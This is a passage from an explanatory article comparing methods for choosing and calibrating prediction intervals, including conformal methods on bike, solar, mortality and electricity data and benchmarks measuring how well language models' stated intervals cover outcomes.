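| ECI | 90.3% | 433.6 | 619.1 |
| Tuned recent errors | 89.9% | 494.3 | 715.8 |
| ResCP | 93.7% | 218.0 | 252.5 |

Without ResCP, a different method is again best on each of the three criteria. SMSCP has the best score, and ECI has the narrowest intervals among the methods that reach 90% coverage. Tuned recent errors come closest to the target coverage, but their score is 71% higher than SMSCP's, and lower scores are better. The same is true if the four other methods that Han and Lin tested are included.

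ResCP also uses similar past situations, but it keeps the sign of each error, so its intervals can extend further on one side than the other. On the bike data it has the best score, and its intervals are the narrowest among the methods that reach the target coverage. It compares poorly only on how close its coverage is to 90%.

The solar data are less clear-cut. Han and Lin used half-hourly readings from five US weather stations. ResCP had the better score at all five, but it covered only 86.7% to 88.9% of outcomes, while SMSCP covered 90.9% to 92.0%. A strict constraint would therefore choose SMSCP everywhere. In Phoenix that seems wasteful:

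| Phoenix, W/m² | Coverage | Mean width | Mean interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMSCP | 92.0% | 188.2 | 252.8 |
| ResCP | 88.3% | 90.8 | 188.5 |

If errors are normally distributed, raising coverage from 88.3% to 90% requires intervals about 5% wider. Even if the solar forecasts required intervals 20% wider, ResCP's would be 109 W/m² wide, far narrower than SMSCP's. Using fresh calibration data to widen ResCP's intervals is probably better than rejecting the method.

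The solar validation block was only 2,190 half-hours, or about 46 days, and the settings chosen on it were then used for more than two and a half years. SMSCP still beat ECI and the five other simpler methods at every station, so the choice can't have been very bad. But 46 days don't cover every season, so rolling-origin validation over a full year would have been a stronger test.

Han and Lin's simulations also show that tuning can make the score worse. When SMSCP keeps 100% of past errors, it is the same as the ordinary rolling conformal method, so with a perfect choice of settings it would never score worse than that method. On a simulated series with changing volatility and only 100 validation cases, it scored 4.126, worse than the rolling method's 4.081. With 300 cases, and the other data blocks also three times as long, it scored better, at 4.127 against 4.163, but it covered 88.9%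 of outcomes, compared with 90.0% for the rolling method.

### When coverage barely depends on the settings

Liu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *SpeedCP*, separate the two tasks. Cross-validation chooses the settings, and a later conformal step takes care of coverage.

SpeedCP lets the half-width of the interval vary smoothly with the features of each case. Its two settings are a bandwidth, which determines how quickly the influence of other cases fades as they become less similar, and a penalty, which makes the half-width vary more smoothly. For each bandwidth on a grid, the algorithm uses all folds but one to compute the half-widths for the whole range of penalties, which is much faster than refitting for each penalty. It then scores these solutions on the fold left out and keeps the bandwidth and penalty with the lowest average quantile loss.

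If the intervals are symmetric around fixed point forecasts, this is the interval score in another form. The half-width serves as a forecast of the 1−α quantile of the absolute error s, and

interval score = (2/α) × quantile loss + 2s.

Suppose the target is 90%, the half-width is 10 and the error is 15. The error exceeds the half-width by 5, so the loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the interval score is 20 × 4.5 + 30 = 120. Adding the width of 20 to a penalty of 20 × 5 also gives 120. The 30 in the first calculation is twice the error, which doesn't depend on the interval, so the loss and the interval score rank the settings in the same order.

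Liu and colleagues checked 25 pairs of settings on simulated data. Coverage was about 90% for all of them, but the size of the intervals varied, and cross-validation chose pairs that gave small intervals. When coverage is this stable, a low score is unlikely to come from a shortfall in coverage, so the forecaster can concentrate on width.

The chosen settings varied widely across one set of repeated simulations. The penalty averaged 166 with a standard deviation of 594, and the bandwidth setting averaged 8.0 with a standard deviation of 11.0. The half-width varied much less, with a mean of 1.16 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Many pairs of settings evidently give similar intervals, so a forecaster can't infer much from the particular pair selected.

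Strictly, the coverage guarantee requires separate data for choosing the settings and for calibration. Liu and colleagues had only 300 calibration cases, so they preferred to use all of them for both tasks. When they instead used half the cases for each task, interval sizes were similar and coverage was only slightly lower. They recommend separate data when there are enough cases. Reusing the data may do more harm when the candidate settings differ more than these did.

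The stable 90% coverage is also an average. When SpeedCP predicted citation counts for research papers, coverage was 92% for papers on computer vision but only 73% for those on machine learning. The point forecasts came from linear regression on word counts, which Liu and colleagues chose as an example of a poor predictor.

### Multipliers from a few validation years

Shang and Haberman (2025), in *Constructing prediction intervals for the age distribution of deaths*, choose the width multiplier that brings coverage closest to the target. They forecast how many of 100,000 people will die at each age, using Japanese life tables from 1975 to 2022. They use 1975 to 1990 for training, 1991 to 2006 for validation and 2007 to 2022 for testing.

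For each horizon from one to 15 years, the method forecasts the validation years from a growing training window and computes the standard deviation of the errors at each of the 111 ages. It then looks for one multiplier that makes the intervals contain the target share of the validation errors across all ages and years. The test intervals extend that many standard deviations to each side of the forecast.

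At one year ahead there are 16 validation years, but at 15 years ahead only two. For one of their models, the multipliers for 80% coverage were:

| Horizon | Validation years | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16 | 1.41 | 1.55 |
| 5 years | 12 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| 10 years | 7 | 3.87 | 6.04 |
| 12 years | 5 | 5.46 | 7.40 |
| 15 years | 2 | 3.35 | 11.84 |

Normal errors centred on zero would need a multiplier of 1.28. The increase in the multiplier more likely comes from bias than from greater uncertainty at longer horizons, which is Shang and Haberman's explanation, because the standard deviation should already reflect a wider spread of errors. A standard deviation measures spread around the average error, so it can be small when all the forecasts are wrong in the same direction. If the two errors at some age are 50 and 54 deaths, their standard deviation is only 2.8, and an interval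 has to extend 19 standard deviations from the forecast to include both. With two validation years, the multiplier depends mostly on how similar the two errors are. Shang and Haberman note the numerical instability at this horizon.

The multiplier method was compared with a simple conformal one, which uses a quantile of the absolute errors at each age. With the best model for women at a 95% target, the multiplier method covered 95.4% of test outcomes and the conformal method 88.6%. But the conformal method had the better mean interval score, 336 against 453. The medians over the 15 horizons were much closer, at 358 and 368, so a few horizons with very poor scores probably explain most of the difference.

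The conformal method's low coverage isn't surprising either. The larger of two errors would cover a third, similar error only two times in three. With the usual "+1" in the rank, a finite 95% interval needs at least 19 errors, and here no age has more than 16. *Think Before You Forecast* (Liang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) returns an infinite interval when there are too few errors. An infinite interval is useless to an insurer, but it shows that there is too little data for a finite 95% one.

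In *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries*, Shang and Haberman (2025) applied the multiplier method to 24 countries, with 20 validation years at the shortest horizon and only two at the longest (19 years). With an 80% target, the gap between actual and target coverage sometimes changed abruptly from one horizon to the next. For men, one version of the model had an average gap of 5 percentage points at five years ahead, 68 at six and 16 at seven. Coverage can exceed an 80% target by at most 20 points, so the 68-point gap means that coverage was far too low. Another version, which differed only in how many components described the age pattern, had a gap of 1.4 points at six years, so a better forecasting model can matter more than the multiplier. Requiring the multipliers to change smoothly with the horizon might also help, because those for long horizons could then draw on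 data from shorter ones.

### Leave-one-out coverage for Gaussian processes

Acharki, Bertoncello and Garnier (2023), in *Robust Prediction Interval Estimation for Gaussian Processes by Cross-Validation Method*, also aim for a coverage target but add a rule for choosing between settings that reach it. A Gaussian process treats the values of an unknown function as jointly normal. Its hyper-parameters include a variance and one or more length scales, which determine how quickly the correlation between the function's values at two points falls with distance. The usual ways to fit them, maximum likelihood and ordinary cross-validation, do not take interval coverage into account.

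The method first fits the hyper-parameters in one of the usual ways, then adjusts them until leave-one-out coverage matches the target. Leave-one-out is k-fold cross-validation with one case per fold. With 500 observations, the forecaster predicts each one from the other 499 and counts how many fall inside their intervals.

A Gaussian process doesn't have to be refitted 500 times for this. If K is the covariance matrix of the observations, including noise, and the process has mean zero, then the leave-one-out error for observation i is

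(K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ,

and its predicted variance is 1/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. One matrix inversion therefore gives all 500 errors and their standard deviations. For a 90% interval, an observation is a hit if its error is at most 1.645 predicted standard deviations.

Suppose 90% of the leave-one-out errors are within 2.0 predicted standard deviations, rather than the 1.645 expected for a normal distribution. Multiplying the whole covariance matrix by (2.0/1.645)², or 1.48, makes every interval 22% wider and brings leave-one-out coverage to 90% without changing the point predictions. Changing the length scales as well could give the same coverage in many other ways, some with much worse predictions.

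Acharki and colleagues choose between them by taking the hyper-parameters whose predictive distribution is closest to the original one in Wasserstein distance. For two normal distributions, the squared distance is the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. The rule therefore corrects coverage while changing the predictions and their stated uncertainty as little as possible. It works best if the first fit was reasonable.

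Leave-one-out coverage still averages over easy and hard cases. *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares* (Allain, Da Veiga and Staber, 2026) therefore chooses length scales by a measure of adaptivity, that is, of whether intervals are wider where the data vary more or the model is less certain. It uses the same measure to set how strongly the method favours symmetric intervals. A separate conformal step then sets average coverage.

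### Electricity prices at four horizons

*conformalForecast* compares five methods on electricity prices in New South Wales in April 2026. All five use the market operator's point forecasts for 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes ahead, so only their intervals differ. The target coverage was 90%, and each method had about 2,400 test intervals per horizon. SCP is split conformal prediction with a separate quantile for each side, WCP gives recent errors more weight, and ACP adjusts its target miss rate. PID adjusts the bounds directly after hits and misses and adds a forecast of the next error. AcMCP is similar but also uses the relation between errors at different horizons. Widths and scores are in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour.

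| Method | Coverage, all horizons | Mean width, all horizons | Score, all horizons | Score, 15 minutes | Score, 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCP | 90.5% | 53.0 | 89.1 | 58.1 | 118.2 |
| WCP | 90.5% | 59.4 | 96.6 | 57.8 | 132.4 |
| ACP | 89.9% | 55.9 | 94.7 | 58.0 | 128.9 |
| PID | 89.0% | 52.8 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 147.3 |
| AcMCP | 88.9% | 47.2 | 90.2 | 56.4 | 121.4 |

AcMCP has the narrowest intervals, but SCP has the best score. AcMCP's intervals are 5.8 dollars narrower than SCP's, and its penalties are 6.9 dollars higher. SCP is also the narrowest method that reaches 90% coverage, so the score and the coverage constraint both select it, while choosing the coverage closest to the target would select ACP. The scores of SCP and AcMCP differ by only about 1%, and the test covers 25 days in one region, so their order could easily change.

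The differences between horizons are larger. PID is clearly the best method at 15 minutes and clearly the worst at 60. Using PID for the first two horizons and SCP for the other two would have given a mean score of 84.6, about 5% better than SCP alone. That figure is too optimistic because it comes from choosing the methods on the test results. To find out whether the combination helps, a forecaster could choose a method for each horizon on the first two weeks and score those choices on the rest.

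The comparison also gives little evidence of how well each method could do with tuning. The package's developers fixed the settings in advance for all horizons, including the learning rate of 0.005, a window of 192 errors (two days) and a weight in WCP that falls by 1% with each older error. WCP's poor result at 60 minutes may be due to that weighting. With equal weights WCP becomes SCP, so testing equal weights among the candidates on a validation period could have revealed the problem.

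## Intervals stated by language models

The forecasters in Denver chose their intervals by judgement, and a language model can do something similar. QuantSightBench, a benchmark from April 2026, prompted GPT-5.1 for the population of greater Montreal in 2027. The model gave about 4.76 million, with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. The width of such a range is not calculated from past errors, so only a comparison with outcomes can show how often ranges like this contain the true value.

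QuantSightBench makes that comparison for 1,000 numerical questions about future events, drawn from a web crawl. About a quarter concern business, finance and technology, and others range from politics to transport and sport. Eleven models gave a lower bound, a median and an upper bound for each question. They answered in three settings: with the question alone, with background information, or with a tool that searches about 320,000 news articles and returns only those published before the outcome was due.

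### Too little coverage at every size

None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage with the search tool and a 90% target. The table shows eight of them, including the best and the worst. The last column estimates how much wider the intervals would have to be, on a log scale, to reach 90% coverage, assuming the errors are normal and centred on the middle of the interval.

| Model | Coverage | Extra width needed |
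|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 31% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 42% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 44% |
| Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 65% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 85% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 89% |

An interval from 100 to 400 would become roughly 81 to 496 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 54 to 740 for DeepSeek v3.2. Both widened intervals are probably still too narrow, since a few errors on questions like these are likely to be much larger than a normal distribution implies.

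Chance can't explain the shortfalls. With 1,000 independent questions, the standard error at 90% coverage is about one percentage point, so even the best model is 11 standard errors short. But the 0.7-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 could easily be due to chance.

News retrieval helped GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 the most. It may not have helped GPT-5.1 at all. GPT-5.1 covered 74.6% with the search tool but 76.0% to 78.4% with background information, depending on the reasoning effort setting. More effort helped Opus 4.5, whose coverage rose from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high effort, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.

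Coverage fell as outcomes got larger. Most models covered more than 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several covered less than half of the latter. The developers conclude that the models handle scale badly. Some of this drop would appear even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, though, because the size of an outcome is unknown in advance. If an interval runs from 20,000 to 90,000 and the outcome is 150,000, the same high outcome puts the question in the largest group and falls outside the interval. Grouping the questions by the model's own median would avoid this problem.

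### Coverage and score together

QuantSightBench also reports a mean log interval score, which uses logarithms so that questions with large values don't dominate. GPT-5.4 scored 7.32, which is poor. If the logarithms are natural, a forecaster whose intervals always contained the true value would get the same score with upper bounds typically 1,500 times the lower ones.

GPT-5.1 covered slightly fewer outcomes than GPT-5.4 but had a clearly better score. Its intervals must have been narrower, or its misses closer to the intervals, or both. Ranking the models by coverage alone would have put GPT-5.4 ahead because of a difference that may be due to chance.

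Sonnet 4.5 had low coverage and a relatively poor score. These results don't establish that its intervals were wide, although the developers infer that they were wide and still missed often. At low effort with background information, its intervals covered 69.9% of outcomes and scored 8.35. That is consistent with upper bounds typically 148 times the lower ones and misses by a factor of about 1.7, but also with upper bounds only 7.4 times the lower ones and misses by a factor of about 2.9. The mean width would show which is closer to the truth.

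A strict 90% coverage constraint would reject all 11 models and so give no ranking, which is the weakness Askanazi and colleagues identified. Lowering the limit to 75% would admit Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 but exclude GPT-5.1, which has a better score and misses the limit by about four questions in 1,000.

Removing the requested coverage level from the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's coverage from 75.3% to 68.2% and worsened its score from 7.32 to 11.44. The developers also requested 80%, 90% and 95% intervals from GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. All three models' coverage was below the requested level in every case, and the shortfall grew as the level rose.

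For GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, however, the score improved as the requested level rose, so a user who wanted 90% intervals from either model would have done better to request 95%. This is true even if the developers doubled the penalty per unit of a miss from 20 to 40 when they raised the level, because the 95% intervals would score even better with a penalty of 20.

### FermiEval

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) studied estimates of existing quantities instead of forecasts. Their benchmark, FermiEval, contains questions such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a whole power of ten (10¹³ for the pennies), and the model gives its interval as two exponents. The researchers used 500 questions for calibration and 500 for testing, and requested intervals at 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%.

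The main models tested were small, cheap models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time on average, and coverage hardly changed with the requested confidence level. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, with scores in powers of ten. The "token probabilities" method instead builds the interval from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible exponent, starting with the most likely.

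| Requested level | Coverage: stated interval | Coverage: token probabilities | Score: stated interval | Score: token probabilities | Score: conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.92 | 33.32 | 20.78 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.58 | 52.70 | 42.68 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.57 | 191.03 | 108.98 |

For 90% intervals, using token probabilities brought coverage much closer to the target but made the score worse, because the extra width raised the score more than the reduction in penalties lowered it.

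For the other two models, the score of the stated intervals was 10.4 and 11 times as high at 99% as at 90%. If the intervals had not changed, the score would have risen at most tenfold, so the misses almost certainly got larger when the models were prompted for 99% intervals.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model bases its intervals on only a random part of the distribution it could infer, as if that part were the whole distribution. If the part holds 65% of the probability, a 90% interval covers 0.9 × 65% = 58.5% of outcomes and a 99.8% interval covers 64.9%. This hypothesis fits the nearly flat coverage, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

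### Conformal adjustment and its cost in width

Conformal prediction can correct a stated interval without any knowledge of how the model produced it. Epstein and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. For each calibration question, measure how far the answer lies outside the interval, counting it as negative if the answer is inside.
2. Sort the 500 distances and take the ⌈501(1−α)⌉-th smallest, q. For a 90% target, this is the 451st.
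3. Move both bounds of every new interval outward by q.

Suppose a model's interval for the pennies is 10⁹ to 10¹¹, which misses the answer by two powers of ten. If q is 2, the interval becomes 10⁷ to 10¹³ and contains the answer.

The adjustment brought coverage close to every requested level. It also lowered the mean score over the three models by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at the 95% level and 59% at the 99% level. The stated intervals were therefore far too narrow by both measures.

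The adjustment widens every interval by the same factor, including those for questions on which the model was already reliable. Each unit of q multiplies the ratio of the upper to the lower bound by 100. At high targets, q depends on very few questions. At 99%, it is the 496th smallest of 500 distances, and at 99.8% it is the largest, so a single bad answer determines how much every interval widens. Epstein and colleagues don't report mean widths, but even the adjusted 90% score of 20.78 is no better than that of intervals that always contain the answer and span almost 21 powers of ten.

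In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (April 2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues multiplied interval widths instead of adding to them. They had 11 models estimate existing statistics on health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning effort did not consistently improve coverage, unlike in QuantSightBench.

For each calibration question, they divided the point estimate's error by the full width of the stated interval. The conformal quantile of these ratios, q, was typically between 2 and 5. They call this a two- to fivefold expansion, but their formula extends the new interval q old widths on each side of the point estimate, so it is 4 to 10 times as wide. If a model estimates that 30% of people smoke, with an interval of 28% to 32%, a q of 3 widens the interval to 18% to 42%. Coverage then came close to 95% in most cases,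 but an interval that wide may be of little use to a health planner.

Multiplying the stated width makes sense when it carries some information about the error. It does in QuantSightBench, where all the models tended to give wider intervals when their errors were larger. But multiplying can't widen an interval of zero width, which FermiEval's prompt tells the model to give if it is confident enough in a single power of ten.

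Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 calibration cases for each model and subject, but a finite 95% interval needs at least 19. They had up to 30 cases per subject, and with 30, the largest ratio sets the interval's width.

### When future questions differ

The coverage guarantee requires the calibration questions and the future ones to be exchangeable. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) states that standard conformal prediction often covers too little when the two sets of questions come from different distributions. An adjustment based on questions about pennies and soup cans is therefore little evidence of how much to adjust intervals for next year's inflation.

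In forecasting, the calibration questions may come from a quiet quarter and the future ones from a crisis. The provider may also replace the model, which changes the errors. Calibration outcomes have to occur after the model's training data ends. If the training data contains some of the answers, the calibration errors will be too small, and so will the adjustment.

A forecast of university intake shows how far coverage can fall, although it doesn't involve a language model. In *Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026), the coverage of 90% conformal intervals calibrated on 2024 data fell from 89.3% to 74.6% in 2025, after the admission rules changed. The mean absolute error rose by 63%, but the intervals became 22% narrower because the method predicted smaller errors from the pattern of the 2024 data.

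Even if the questions are exchangeable, applying the same adjustment to all of a model's intervals on QuantSightBench could bring overall coverage to 90% but leave coverage too low on questions about very large quantities. Grouping questions by the size of the model's median forecast and adjusting each group separately would help.

### Results on newer models

Intervals from more recent models don't always fall short of their stated coverage. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used language models to predict the results of economics experiments from their published plans. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers that first appeared in 2026. In results from November 2026, 80% intervals from GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 covered between 74.7% and 82.9% of the reported effects. GPT-5.1's intervals covered 65.3%,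 and it was the only model whose coverage differed significantly from 80%.

Newer models aren't the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6's coverage fell more than 16 points short in QuantSightBench. Vivalt requested a lower coverage level, and the prompt told the models to allow for sampling error as well as uncertainty about the effect. Most effects were also small on a common scale, which may have made a sensible width easier to guess than for questions whose answers range from fractions to millions. Questions from the same paper tend to share errors, so the samples are effectively smaller than the number of questions suggests. GPT-6 Astra's results come from only 21 papers, so the test could easily miss a shortfall of a few points.

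In *Predictive Credit* (October 2026), language models' 80% intervals for the results of machine-learning experiments covered only 45.8% to 53.5% of outcomes, depending on the context in the prompt. The fullest context made the intervals about 21% wider on average. If errors were normally distributed, the intervals would have to be 75% to 110% wider to reach 80% coverage.

Language models can also calculate intervals by writing and running code. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested this on artificial datasets with known causal effects. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

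Leban and colleagues divide each interval score by a measure of scale and cap the result at 10 so that a few extreme misses don't dominate the mean. The cap weakens the incentive to report honest intervals, because when the correct interval is wide enough to score above 10 before the cap, a narrow one can't score worse and may score much better. This problem is similar to Casella's paradox.
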